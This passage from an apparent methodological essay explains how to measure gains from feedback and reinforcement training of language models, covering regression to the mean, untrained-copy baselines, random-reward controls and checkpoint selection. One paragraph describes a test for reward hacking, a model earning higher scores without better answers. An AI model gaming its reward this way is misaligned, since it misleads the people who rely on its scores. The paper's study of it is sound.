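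The timing of the successes is another reason for caution. Code plus facts solved 17 units in the first two rounds and blind resampling solved 8, so an experiment that stopped there would have favoured feedback. Blind resampling then caught up, solving 7 new units in the third round and 11 in the fourth. Its expected number of new solutions can't rise from one round to the next, because it draws the same way every time and the easier units tend to drop out first. The later increase was therefore due to luck, and the early gap might have been too.

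Feedback may help more when the failed program is nearly right. On the 109 units whose best earlier program had passed at least a third of the public tests, İşcan found that code plus facts led blind resampling by 10. On the 159 units where no earlier program had passed any test, it trailed by 8. He had chosen the first group after seeing the results, so he ran a new experiment on 69 such units. In that experiment, code plus facts led blind resampling by 6 (p = 0.073) and the placebo by only 1 (p = 0.50).

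İşcan treats this as a failure to replicate, but the lead over blind resampling hardly shrank as a share of units, from 9.2 to 8.7 percentage points. The new experiment instead undermines the idea that the test facts caused the lead. The placebo condition also beat blind resampling, by 5 units, so any advantage may come from keeping the nearly correct code in the prompt. İşcan also tried richer feedback, including a record of what the program had returned on each test, but this again beat its placebo by only one unit.

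*Falsification, Not Exposure* is a preprint by a single author, who registered his hypotheses in his own version-control system rather than with an outside body. His automatic checks also reported failures in both the main run and the sixth condition. He traced these to faults in the checks and published both the original and the corrected verdicts. The larger limitation is that the models were small, and a stronger model may make better use of its failed code. However, İşcan cites a 2025 study by K. Zheng and colleagues in which repair over several turns could also do worse than independent sampling with an equal number of outputs.

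### Why a model may repeat its failure

Failed code may do harm because language models tend to copy from their prompts. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this tendency in six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. In a simulated office, the models issued commands, known as tool calls, to look up contacts or write files. Gumaan wrote the wrong calls himself by altering correct ones. He then computed the probability of each wrong call before and after adding a record of its failure to the prompt. He did not draw outputs or select them by their scores, so regression to the mean does not affect the result.

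The record of the failure made every model more likely to repeat the same wrong call. That call's average share of the probability among four candidate calls rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The rise was smaller in the larger models of each family, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the system had received the call, 83 per cent of the effect remained, so the main cause was the presence of the call in the prompt. Telling the model not to repeat failed calls left the probability almost unchanged. Replacing the call with a short description of the error removed 76 per cent of the effect.

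Success did not increase when repetition fell in Gumaan's test, in which Qwen2.5-0.5B attempted 24 tasks with up to six steps each and always chose the most probable token.

| Treatment of a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and error message | 10 | 31% |
| Keep them and add an instruction not to repeat | 14 | 24% |
| Replace the call with a description of the error | 8 | 16% |
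| Delete the failed attempt | 8 | 80% |
| Keep the call but block the model from writing it again | 10 | 8% |

Blocking repeats cut them to 8 per cent, but the model solved no more tasks. With the instruction it solved four more, although the effect on repetition could have been due to chance. The reason for this gain is unclear because the test used only 24 tasks and one small model.

Deleting the failed attempt is the same as blind resampling, except that these models did not sample at random, so the same prompt produced the same wrong call. This explains the 80 per cent. At temperature zero, blind resampling is too weak a baseline for judging feedback, because adding any text, even irrelevant text, might change the output. A placebo of similar length and layout is then the better comparison.

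Gumaan also cites Zhanfu Yang's *Why Retrying Fails* (2026), an analysis of agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. Yang found that treating retries as independent overestimates success within three attempts by 17.4 points, and attributes this to the failed attempts left in the context. A similar gap can arise even if those failed attempts do no harm, because the tasks that remain after a failure are harder on average. If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent across tasks, assuming that every attempt succeeds half the time predicts 87.5 per cent success within three attempts, but blind resampling achieves only 75 per cent. Only a comparison with fresh draws on the same tasks can separate the two causes.

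### Whether the model responds to the feedback at all

Repeated draws also serve as a baseline for testing whether feedback changes a model's behaviour. In *Prior or Feedback?*, Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026) had the model deepseek-v4-pro choose training settings for a neural network that predicts physical processes. The model had 20 trials in each search and saw the error score of every earlier choice.

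Chan and Mora Jimenez went back to decisions from these searches and asked for the next proposal again, with the prompt unchanged, with the scores rewritten in scientific notation, or with the scores shuffled among the earlier choices. The table gives the share of new proposals that differed from the original.

| Setting | Identical prompt | Scores rewritten | Scores shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps predicted in training | 14.4% | 11.1% | 49.6% |
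| Loss function | 15.9% | 16.7% | 40.4% |
| Learning-rate schedule | 14.1% | 13.3% | 25.9% |
| Optimiser | 6.3% | 7.0% | 7.8% |

Sampling again with an identical prompt changed the loss function in about one proposal in six. A researcher who shuffled the scores without this baseline would count those random changes as responses to feedback. Shuffling the scores caused much more change than either control in all 18 searches, so the model was using the scores.

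The model found better settings than random search in all 36 comparisons, but this does not establish that the scores led to better choices. Its first proposal, made before it had seen any score, was typically already better than 91.7 per cent of random choices. Chan and Mora Jimenez therefore do not claim that feedback explains the advantage. The equivalent of blind resampling would be to draw 20 proposals from the same model with the scores withheld.

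## Measuring the gain with fresh samples and an untrained copy

Training changes the model's parameters, so outputs drawn afterwards can't show how often the old model would have succeeded. To measure that, a developer needs new outputs from an untrained copy, meaning the model as it was before this training. These outputs serve as a baseline, as blind resampling does when feedback is given in the prompt.

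### The basic design

The measurement takes six steps:

1. Draw one output for each prompt from the current model and grade it.
2. Select the prompts to train on, for example all those whose output failed.
3. Save a copy of the model and leave it unchanged.
4. Train a second copy on the selected prompts.
5. Draw fresh samples for the selected prompts from both copies, with the same settings and the same grader.
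6. Subtract the untrained copy's success rate from the trained copy's.

The "before" score has to come from fresh outputs of the untrained copy, not from the first outputs, although the same model produced both. The developer selected the prompts because the first outputs failed, so the average score of those outputs is 0 however able the model is. The fresh outputs played no part in the selection, so their score equals, on average, the model's true success rate on the selected prompts.

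Suppose the developer has 1,000 prompts with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. About 500 fail on the first draw. On fresh samples for those 500 prompts, the untrained copy succeeds 33.3 per cent of the time and the trained copy 38 per cent. Measured from the first draw, when all of them failed, the gain looks like 38 percentage points. The real gain is 4.7 points, and the other 33.3 are regression to the mean.

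The number of extra draws can be small. In *Regression Effects*, the experimenter Dr. X retested his modified program on only its ten worst problems. He could still have used those problems if he had also rerun the old program on them, which would have taken ten more runs.

A developer could avoid sampling the untrained copy by calculating its expected score from the formula μ(1 − ρ). *A New View of Statistics*, an online guide for sports scientists, recommends a control group over such corrections, because they are biased if the reliability comes from a dissimilar study. In the example, the reliability, ρ, is 1/3. A developer who took a value of 0.5 from another set of prompts would expect the untrained copy to score 25 per cent and report a gain of 13 points.

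The gain of 4.7 points applies only to the failed prompts, which are harder than average. If training removes 7 per cent of the failures on every prompt, a success rate of p becomes p + 0.07(1 − p), and the results are as follows.

| First output | Prompts | First score | Untrained copy | Trained copy | Apparent change | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 500 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.380 | +0.380 | +0.047 |
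| Succeeded | 500 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.690 | −0.310 | +0.023 |
| All prompts | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.535 | +0.035 | +0.035 |

Training helped both groups, but the apparent changes suggest that it greatly improved scores on the hard prompts and lowered them on the easy ones. Campbell and Stanley, in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, a guide to experiments in education, warn that researchers make this mistake even when they have a control group, because they use it to measure the average effect but ignore it when asking which students gained most. Researchers can avoid the mistake by dividing the control group by first score in the same way, as the table does with the untrained copy.

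The last row involves no selection, so it can be measured without an untrained copy. A developer who no longer has the old model can count the changes over all 1,000 prompts. On average, 190 prompts go from failure to success and 155 from success to failure. The difference, 35 prompts, is the 3.5-point gain.

Fresh samples and an untrained copy don't remove ordinary sampling error. With one fresh output per prompt from each copy, the standard error of the 4.7-point gain is about 2.7 points, so a developer would want several outputs per prompt.

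### When fresh samples share the old luck

A fresh sample removes regression only if its luck is independent of the first draw's. Campbell and Stanley describe students who get coaching because they failed a classroom exam. They take one form of a standard test straight away and another form three months later. The exam probably correlates more closely with the immediate test than with the later one, so the students' scores regress less on the first test than on the second, and they rise between the two even if the coaching was useless.

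The same can happen with an agent that fails a set of tasks because a website is down. If the developer resamples from the untrained copy within the hour, it fails again because the site is still down. The trained copy runs a week later, when the site works, so its better results look like an effect of training. Alternating between the two copies over the same period avoids this.

The grader can also change over time. Campbell and Stanley suggest mixing essays written before and after a course so that the grader doesn't know which came first. The same precaution works when a person or a language model judges the outputs of two copies.

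A developer can check the whole procedure by comparing two fresh batches from the untrained copy, where the measured gain should be close to zero. The rewritten scores served as a similar check in Chan and Mora Jimenez's study of feedback.

### Choosing at random which failures to train on

Comparing the two copies measures everything the training did to the selected prompts, but it doesn't separate what the model learned from a particular prompt from what it learned from the others. To separate the two, the developer can randomly divide the 500 prompts that failed on the first draw, train on 250 and leave out the other 250 as a control group. As Campbell and Stanley point out, random assignment means the control group regresses as much as the treated group, so regression cancels out of the difference between them.

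If nothing the model learns on one prompt carries over to another, the trained copy scores 0.38 on the treated prompts and 0.333 on the left-out prompts, and the difference is again 0.047. But people train models hoping that learning will carry over, in which case the left-out prompts would also improve.

| Failed prompts | Untrained copy | Trained copy |
|---|---|---|
| 250 used in training | 0.333 | 0.380 |
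| 250 left out | 0.333 | 0.360 |

Within the trained copy, the treated prompts lead the left-out prompts by only 0.02. This is the extra benefit of training on a prompt itself, and it leaves out the 0.027 that the left-out prompts gained from training on the others. If training had instead lowered the left-out prompts to 0.32, the lead would be 0.06, more than the true gain of 0.047. Comparing with the untrained copy corrects both errors because it shows how far the left-out prompts have moved, which drawing more samples from the trained copy can't show.

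Assigning whole topics instead of single prompts reduces the spread, since practice on date functions probably helps less with geometry than with other date functions. But a set with ten topics has only ten units to assign, no matter how many prompts each topic contains.

Campbell and Stanley discuss a memory experiment from the 1890s with the same structure. Jost prepared lists of nonsense syllables, some for massed practice and others for practice spread over several days. One person, Professor G. E. Müller, learned all the lists, 40 in each way. Spaced practice worked better, but later research found this advantage only in people who learn many lists, whose memories of one list interfere with those of another. Müller's results could not have shown this limit, because he learned every list under the same conditions of interference.

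Testing a trained model on many prompts can establish what happened in that training run, but other runs of the same method may turn out differently. To show that the method works, the developer has to repeat the training, each time with a new random seed, the number that determines the random choices during training.

After assigning the prompts, the developer must also keep all of them in the analysis. Campbell and Stanley recommend this for students who miss their sessions, since those who attend tend to be more conscientious. In GRPO, a missed session corresponds to a group whose outputs all earn the same reward and so produce no reward-based update. With groups of eight, this happens on about 22 per cent of the failed prompts in the example, mostly ones that the model almost never solves. If the developer drops these prompts from the treated group, the rest have an average success rate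 of 0.38 before any learning, compared with 0.33 for the left-out group. This creates a false gain of nearly 5 points, as large as the real one.

### Held-out prompts and difference-in-differences

Held-out prompts are a sample that the developer sets aside before drawing any outputs and never uses for training. Because they weren't chosen by their scores, regression to the mean doesn't affect a comparison of the trained and untrained copies on them. They measure how well the model does on new prompts, which matters most to its users, but they can't show what happened to the penalised prompts. If the model improves on the trained prompts but not on similar held-out ones, it has probably memorised answers.

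Held-out prompts are a poor control group for prompts that failed. A common method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the treated group:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

This removes any change that affects both groups equally, but regression affects only the group selected for its failures. If the developer uses the first draw as the "before" score and the held-out prompts stay at 0.5, the result is

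(0.38 − 0) − (0.5 − 0.5) = 0.38

which is the naive gain again. With the untrained copy's fresh score of 0.333 in place of 0, the result is 0.047.

Other changes may still affect the two groups unequally. Suppose the developer replaces the grader between the two measurements, and the new one accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers. Prompts with an average success rate of 0.333 gain 6.7 points and prompts with an average of 0.5 gain 5, so 1.7 points of false gain remain after the subtraction. Keeping the old outputs and regrading everything with the new grader is safer.

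### Why matching on observed scores undercorrects

A developer who has trained on every failed prompt has no random control group left. Untrained prompts with the same observed score are a poor substitute if they come from a set with a different average. In the earlier example, the easy and hard prompts had averages of 0.9 and 0.2, and the reliability was 1/3 in each set. A failed easy prompt therefore succeeds on 60 per cent of redraws and a failed hard one on 13 per cent. If the developer trains on failed easy prompts and uses failed hard ones as controls, the trained prompts will be about 47 percentage points ahead even if the training did nothing.

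The two sets originally differed by 70 points, so matching has removed only a third of the gap. The prediction equation explains why. If two prompts have the same observed score r but come from sets with means μ₁ and μ₂, their expected success rates differ by

[μ₁ + ρ(r − μ₁)] − [μ₂ + ρ(r − μ₂)] = (1 − ρ)(μ₁ − μ₂)

Matching on a score with reliability ρ therefore leaves the fraction 1 − ρ of the difference in place.

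Kahneman (1965), in *Control of Spurious Association and the Reliability of the Controlled Variable*, called this undercorrection and found the same bias in analysis of covariance and partial correlation, two statistical adjustments that researchers use in place of matching. Meehl (1970), in *Nuisance Variables and the Ex Post Facto Design*, added that the literature "abounds in examples of failure to recognize this difficulty".

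The problem was already known in educational research. Thorndike (1942), in *Regression Fallacies in the Matched Groups Experiment*, showed that groups matched on one measure will differ systematically on others if they come from different populations. The size and direction of the difference depend on how far apart the populations are on both measures and on how closely the measures correlate. A developer who matches prompts on one grader's scores and then compares them on another's can therefore get a false gain or loss.

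Kahneman's remedy is to match on true scores instead of observed ones, which requires knowing the reliability. Suppose the developer draws eight outputs for each easy and hard prompt, which raises the reliability to 0.8. The estimated success rate is then 0.64 for a hard prompt with six successes and 0.78 for an easy one with six. The hard prompt should therefore be matched with an easy prompt that has between four and five successes.

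The direction of the error is predictable. Campbell and Stanley consider therapy patients matched with people from the general population who are equally dissatisfied with themselves. These controls are unusually dissatisfied for their population, so their scores move back towards their population's higher average satisfaction, and the therapy looks less effective than it is. Likewise, training on hard prompts looks less effective than it is if the matched controls come from an easier set.

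Matching does no harm if the developer then assigns prompts at random. The developer can pair failed prompts that have similar estimated success rates and toss a coin to decide which prompt in each pair to train on. The random choice prevents bias, and the pairing makes the comparison more precise.

### Choosing the best checkpoint or seed

Developers usually save several versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and report the best one. Suppose training has no effect and all ten checkpoints have a true success rate of 50 per cent on a set of 100 prompts. If the success rates for individual prompts are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, each checkpoint's score has a standard deviation of 4.1 points, and the best of the ten will score 56.3 per cent on average. That looks like a gain of more than 6 points over an untrained score of 50 per cent.

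The chosen checkpoint's score falls back to about 50 per cent on fresh outputs. If the checkpoints really differ, the chosen one may also suit those 100 prompts unusually well, and fresh outputs on the same prompts won't reveal that. The final report should therefore use a score from new prompts where possible.

*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), a study of how accuracy can rise and then collapse when models train themselves, uses the peak checkpoint as one of its comparison points. The next score after a peak will probably be lower even if the model is stable, so researchers should also rescore the peak checkpoint before measuring a collapse.

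Fresh outputs may confirm that the model from the best seed is better than the others, but its score would still overstate the training method's average. The same study reports an accuracy of 24.2 ± 7.8 per cent over three seeds for a plain training method on Python tasks. If 7.8 is the standard deviation between seeds, the best of three would on average exceed the method's average by about 6.6 points. The best model's fresh score is useful to someone who wants to use that model, but someone who repeats the training with a new seed should expect the average over all the seeds.

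### Prompts on which every output failed

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) changes GRPO so that the model also learns from prompts on which every output failed. Rewards for those prompts come from a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning, while rewards for all other prompts still come from the program that checks the final answer.

This rule selects prompts using a noisy score, so the model would solve some of them on further draws anyway. Someone who followed only those prompts could mistake this improvement for an effect of the new rewards.

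Agrawal and colleagues avoid the mistake by counting the prompts with no successful output across the whole dataset, before and after one pass of ordinary GRPO through the training data. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of such prompts fell from 45.6 to 39.9 per cent on MATH and from 82.9 to 78.2 per cent on DAPO-MATH. This count involves no selection, so regression to the mean can't explain the falls.

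They did use a selected set in a test for reward hacking, in which a model earns higher scores without giving better answers. The set contained prompts that still earned no reward after an epoch of GRPO. They used it to compare GRPO, VeriGate and a method that trains directly on the process reward model's overall score for an answer. If all the results come from outputs drawn after the selection, luck in the selection doesn't favour any of the methods. The answer checker's reward also stayed close to zero for all three, so bad luck probably put few of these prompts in the set.

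VeriGate's main results come from six mathematics benchmarks. Agrawal and colleagues report that the relative improvement over GRPO, averaged across the benchmarks, was about 20 per cent for the smaller model and 12 per cent for one with seven billion parameters. Average accuracy rose from 24.8 per cent with GRPO to 27.8 per cent with VeriGate for the smaller model, and from 42.0 to 43.6 per cent for the larger one. On AIME-24, which has 30 questions, the larger model's 50 per cent improvement is one more correct answer. Regression doesn't explain these differences, because no one selected the benchmarks by the models' scores, though chance may explain some of them. The results also compare two trained models, so they don't show how much either method improved on the untrained one.

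### Baselines measured with the wrong settings

A "before" score that is too low makes training look more effective than it was, and bad luck is only one possible reason for that. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including one on rewards unrelated to the answers. Most of them reported a score for the untrained model well below the one published by its developer or in a standardised evaluation. In quite a few cases, the trained model's score was lower than a properly measured score for the untrained model.

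Chandak and colleagues suggest that the papers used the wrong answer format, temperature or output length limit, or a program that failed to recognise right answers. Unlike regression to the mean, these faults persist when the developer draws new samples. Suppose a model solves half of its problems, but a length limit cuts off a fifth of its right answers. It scores about 40 per cent however often the developer repeats the test. If training only teaches it to write shorter answers, it scores 50 per cent under the same limit.

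The basic design would show a gain of 10 points here, even though both copies have the same settings and all the samples are fresh. The gain is real under that limit, but the developer could have got it without training by raising the limit. Before comparing the copies, the developer has to find settings that let the untrained copy perform as well as it can. If its score rises when the developer draws new samples with the old settings, the first score was low by chance, but a rise that appears only with new settings suggests a fault in the test.

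Chandak and colleagues compared published figures without rerunning all the models, so their explanations are partly guesses. They acknowledge that some comparisons are not entirely fair, because Qwen's official scores came from prompts that included worked examples, while some of the trained models were given none. But they argue that a reasoning gain from training should at least exceed the gain from a few examples in the prompt.

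### Unequal numbers of attempts

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to make a trained model look better. Some papers count a problem as solved if any of several outputs from the trained model is right, but allow the untrained model fewer outputs. As in the comparison of five rounds of feedback with a single answer, the extra attempts produce a gap even if the two models are equally good. Giving both models the same number of attempts removes this gap, but fresh samples don't, because the gap doesn't come from selection on a noisy score.

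Tu and colleagues retested published models with the same answer checker and averaged each model's score over 32 single outputs per problem. Some of their results for the AIME-24 competition are below.

| Trained model | Published score (%) | Score on retest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | 46.70 | 30.94 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | 39.33 | 31.46 |
| Polaris-7B-Preview | 72.60 | 66.46 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.10 | 38.54 |
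| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 50.00 | 51.56 |

Across all the benchmarks, 8 of the 14 published scores were higher than the retest scores and 6 were lower. Tu and colleagues treat the gaps as evidence that scores depend heavily on how researchers run a test, since the published figures also differed in prompts, dataset versions and averaging methods. The comparison covers only trained models. A lower retest score therefore does not by itself mean a smaller gain, because the untrained model might also score lower under the same conditions.

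Regression to the mean could account for part of the largest gap. A score of 46.7 per cent is 14 right answers out of 30, so it may come from a single run. If the true success rate is 30.94 per cent, the standard deviation of a single run is at most 8.4 points, so one run would rarely score 15.8 points too high. The best of several runs or checkpoints could more easily score that high.

To make gains comparable, Tu and colleagues ask researchers to give the trained and untrained models the same number of attempts and to plot accuracy against that number for both. They also ask researchers to report the average and a measure of spread over at least three seeds. They still think training with verifiable rewards is effective, but would treat claims of better reasoning as provisional until the results pass such checks.

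## Rewards given at random or copied from another model

Comparing a trained model with an untrained copy measures every effect of training, including those that would occur even if the rewards carried no information about which outputs were good. For example, training can get a model used to a prompt format or strengthen habits it already has. To separate such effects from learning, a developer can train another copy in the same way and with the same number of rewards, but assign the rewards without regard to its outputs.

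Assigning rewards or penalties without regard to an output's quality also removes regression to the mean from a comparison of consecutive outputs. Suppose the developer tosses a coin to decide which of 100 date functions to penalise, and the success rate is 0.6. About 50 outputs get a penalty, and about 30 of those are successes, the same rate as in the whole set. If the penalty has no effect, about 30 of the outputs that follow them also succeed, so on average the comparison shows no improvement.

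### Random, shuffled and yoked rewards

There are several ways to cut the link, and they keep different things the same as in real training.

| Control | Source of each reward | What matches real training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A coin toss with a fixed probability | The number of updates, and the average number of rewards if the probability is set to the success rate |
| Shuffled | The real rewards for the same group of outputs, in random order | The link between a prompt's difficulty and its number of rewards |
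| Yoked | The record of another copy that trains on real rewards | The exact number and order of the rewards, including any rise as the other copy improves |

Shuffling rewards within a group does not completely remove the link between an output and its own reward. In a group of eight, an output gets its own reward back one time in eight, so one eighth of the true gradient remains if the baseline is fixed. GRPO removes this remainder because it subtracts the group's average reward, which is also what each output receives on average after shuffling.

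A random reward is like a grader that accepts wrong answers as often as right ones. The factor 1 − a − c from the discussion of grader errors is then zero, so the expected update is also zero and accuracy should change only by chance.

### A model that improved on random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) still found a large gain. They trained ten models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families with GRPO, using 16 outputs per prompt and several reward rules. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which solved 49.4 per cent of the MATH-500 benchmark before training, improved under every rule.

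| An output earns a reward if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| its answer is right | 29.1 |
| its answer matches the most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| its answer matches a wrong answer the model often gave | 24.1 |
| a coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| it puts an answer in a box | 13.8 |

Sampling error cannot explain a gain of 21.4 points, because random variation in the outputs gives a score on 500 problems a standard deviation of at most 2.2 points. Regression to the mean cannot explain it either, because nobody chose the problems by their scores.

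The gain hardly depended on how many rewards the model received. Reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and even 0.001 also raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points, although at 0.001 only about one output in each batch of 1,024 received a reward. With a probability of zero, the model did not change because all advantages were zero.

Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B began to improve only after 100 training steps. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 10.2 points and true rewards raised it by 15.3. But on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than any of the models, true rewards had a clear advantage, and the other reward rules changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

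### Clipping and existing habits

Shao and colleagues' explanation starts from clipping. GRPO updates the model several times on each batch of outputs, and clipping takes effect once a token's probability has risen or fallen by more than 20 per cent from its value before those updates. Random rewards push the probability up and down equally often, so the pushes cancel within these limits. Beyond them, clipping blocks pushes further from the original value but allows pushes back towards it.

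Clipping affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. The upper limit for a token with probability 0.85 is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never limits its increase. A token with probability 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024. Shao and colleagues infer that clipping strengthens whatever the model already tends to do.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although it cannot run the code. Before training, 65 per cent of its answers contained code, and it was right in 60.9 per cent of those answers and 28.0 per cent of the rest. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6 per cent. If both accuracies had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised overall accuracy from 49.4 to about 59.5 per cent, roughly half of the reported gain.

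The same habit of writing code explains why other models might not benefit. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98 per cent of its answers but was more accurate without it. When Shao and colleagues made every answer open with a sentence announcing the use of Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose to 64.4 per cent without any training, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent.

Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways to test its role. Without clipping, the gain was no longer reliable. Some runs still improved a lot and others got worse, depending on the random seed. Two of these ways also cut the number of updates to an eighth, which could have reduced the gain by itself. The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism to future work, but they state the clipping explanation more firmly in the abstract they revised in February 2026.

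Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also trace the effect to the algorithm. In their experiments, accuracy stayed flat under random rewards with two simpler methods, RLOO and REBEL, but could rise or fall considerably with GRPO and the related method PPO. In a simple choice problem with no language model, GRPO drifted towards the options that were more likely at the start, while REINFORCE did not.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the role of clipping. When they repeated the training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping never affected more than 0.2 per cent of tokens. The model often improved without clipping and could decline with it. They also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping.

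That ratio alone does not rule out clipping. Under random rewards the ordinary part averages zero, but the part due to clipping may not, and over many updates a small consistent push can add up to more than larger random ones. If the push were one seventeenth the size of the noise, its total would match the accumulated noise after about 300 independent updates. The improvement without clipping is better evidence against the clipping explanation, though Shao and colleagues also saw it in some runs and attributed it to chance.

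### Memorised answers or a strong model

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's training data included MATH-500. They gave models only the first 60 per cent of each problem's text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text exactly for 54.6 per cent of the problems and answered 53.6 per cent correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, Qwen completed none of the problems exactly and answered 2 per cent correctly.

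They repeated the random-reward experiment on MATH-500 and again found a gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. They then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised. True rewards steadily improved its accuracy, random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined its accuracy.

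Part of the apparent gain on MATH-500 may come from a baseline that was too low. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat format lowers the untrained model's score, and that training largely restored the score the model gets without the format. Chandak and colleagues list *Spurious Rewards* among papers with doubtful baselines.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the layers of the model involved in producing memorised answers. To identify them, it uses questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, which it treats as leaked. This selects questions by their change in score. If the answers were sampled randomly, some of those questions would have gone from wrong to right without any training, through luck rather than memory.

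Chen and colleagues argue that the model's strength on the training problems matters more than contamination. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, though training broke down at around step 150. The model also improved with clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less, though it may also be contaminated. On difficult AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B drifted without improving, while two stronger models gained.

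Their theory is less convincing than these results. In a group of G outputs with n right answers, they calculate that random rewards cost the right answers an average of

n(G − n) / G

in credit compared with true rewards. For 16 outputs this is 4 when 8 are right, and falls to 1.75 when 14 are right, which fits the steadier training of strong models. But it is also 1.75 when only 2 are right. Chen and colleagues add that, for a strong model, less of the loss comes from rewarding wrong answers. Neither point explains why accuracy should rise, since the right answers still get an average credit of zero.

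How good Qwen already was at the task could also explain the result on generated arithmetic, because those problems may have been hard for it as well as new. *Mirage or Method?* likewise concludes that findings such as gains from random rewards depend on whether the model can already solve the task within several attempts.

### Identical outputs and rewards, different gains

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested the role of the starting model more directly. They took two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pre-training and one from shortly afterwards, after training had moved to more task-focused data. Each version generated a set of answers to synthetic arithmetic problems. The researchers then trained both versions on each set, and each answer had the same random reward whichever version was being trained. Each row of the table summarises 16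 runs.

| Version that wrote the answers | Version trained | Accuracy before (%) | Average gain (points) | Accuracy in the best run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later | Later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later version gained more on average from the same answers and rewards, so the quality of the rewarded answers cannot fully explain the gains. Neither can memorised test problems, because the problems were synthetic. However, the average in the second row depends on a single run that reached 80 per cent. The other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points on average.

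Updates that average zero can still change average accuracy. In the two-answer model, a success rate of 0.1 corresponds to θ = −2.2. If random rewards raise θ by 2 in half of the runs and lower it by 2 in the other half, the average θ is unchanged, but the success rates become 0.45 and 0.01, with an average of 0.23. A weak model's success rate has much more room to rise than to fall, so a few lucky runs can produce an average gain. By the same arithmetic, a model that starts at 0.9 would lose accuracy on average, so this effect cannot explain the gains of strong models.

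In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training problems with random tokens. They kept the instruction to solve a maths problem in one condition and removed it in the other. With the instruction, a later version of the model improved from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent accuracy on real test problems in the best of 32 runs. Without it, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent. The instruction may prompt the model to produce a useful style of answer, which random updates can strengthen by chance.

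*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, describes the cause of these gains as an open question, because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The explanations are also compatible, since an algorithm that strengthens a model's existing habits will raise its benchmark score whether the habit is using a good method or recalling the answers.

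### Why random rewards are not a placebo

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, but the updates they cause can still change the model. They are therefore a control for the effects of training. A developer who wants to know what the model could do before training still needs the untrained copy.

With all three copies, the developer can compare the one trained with true rewards to each of the other two. In Shao and colleagues' experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the copy trained with true rewards scored 29.1 points higher than the untrained copy and 7.7 points higher than the copy trained with random rewards. The other 21.4 points of the gain may still have depended partly on right answers, because the two kinds of training can reach similar scores by different routes. With true rewards, for example, the model's use of Python first rose and then fell as it got better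 at reasoning in words.

The effect of random rewards also varies between versions of one model. At the end of OLMo-2's pre-training, Mao and colleagues found an average gain of 79.5 points from true rewards and 4.3 from random ones. In the next version they tested, random rewards gave an average gain of 26.8 points, and four of the eight runs ended between 59 and 77.5 per cent. Across twelve versions from that stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. One random-reward run is therefore a poor control, and its result may not apply to another model.

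### Yoked animals and Church's objection

Psychologists use yoked controls to test whether an outcome affects an animal differently when the animal's own actions produce it. They pair the animals and randomly choose one of each pair to control the outcomes. Its partner gets the same outcomes at the same times, whatever the partner does.

The best-known example is Seligman and Maier's 1967 experiment with dogs. One dog in each pair could end an electric shock by pressing a panel with its head. The other, "yoked" dog received the same number of shocks, each of the same length, but its panel did nothing. A day later, the dogs could escape shocks by jumping over a low barrier. Dogs that had been able to end the earlier shocks learned to do this as well as dogs that had never been shocked, while most of the yoked dogs did not learn it.

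Russell Church identified a flaw in the design in 1964, in *Systematic Effect of Random Error in the Yoked Control Design*. The animal that produces the outcomes gets them at times that suit it, but those times may not suit its partner. Suppose food makes a hungry animal 10 units more active and does not affect one that is not hungry. Half of the animals are hungry in the morning and half in the afternoon, and they work for food only when hungry. An animal with control always gets food when it is hungry, but its partner is hungry at that moment in only half of the pairs. The animals with control become 10 units more active on average and their partners 5, even though control itself has no effect on activity.

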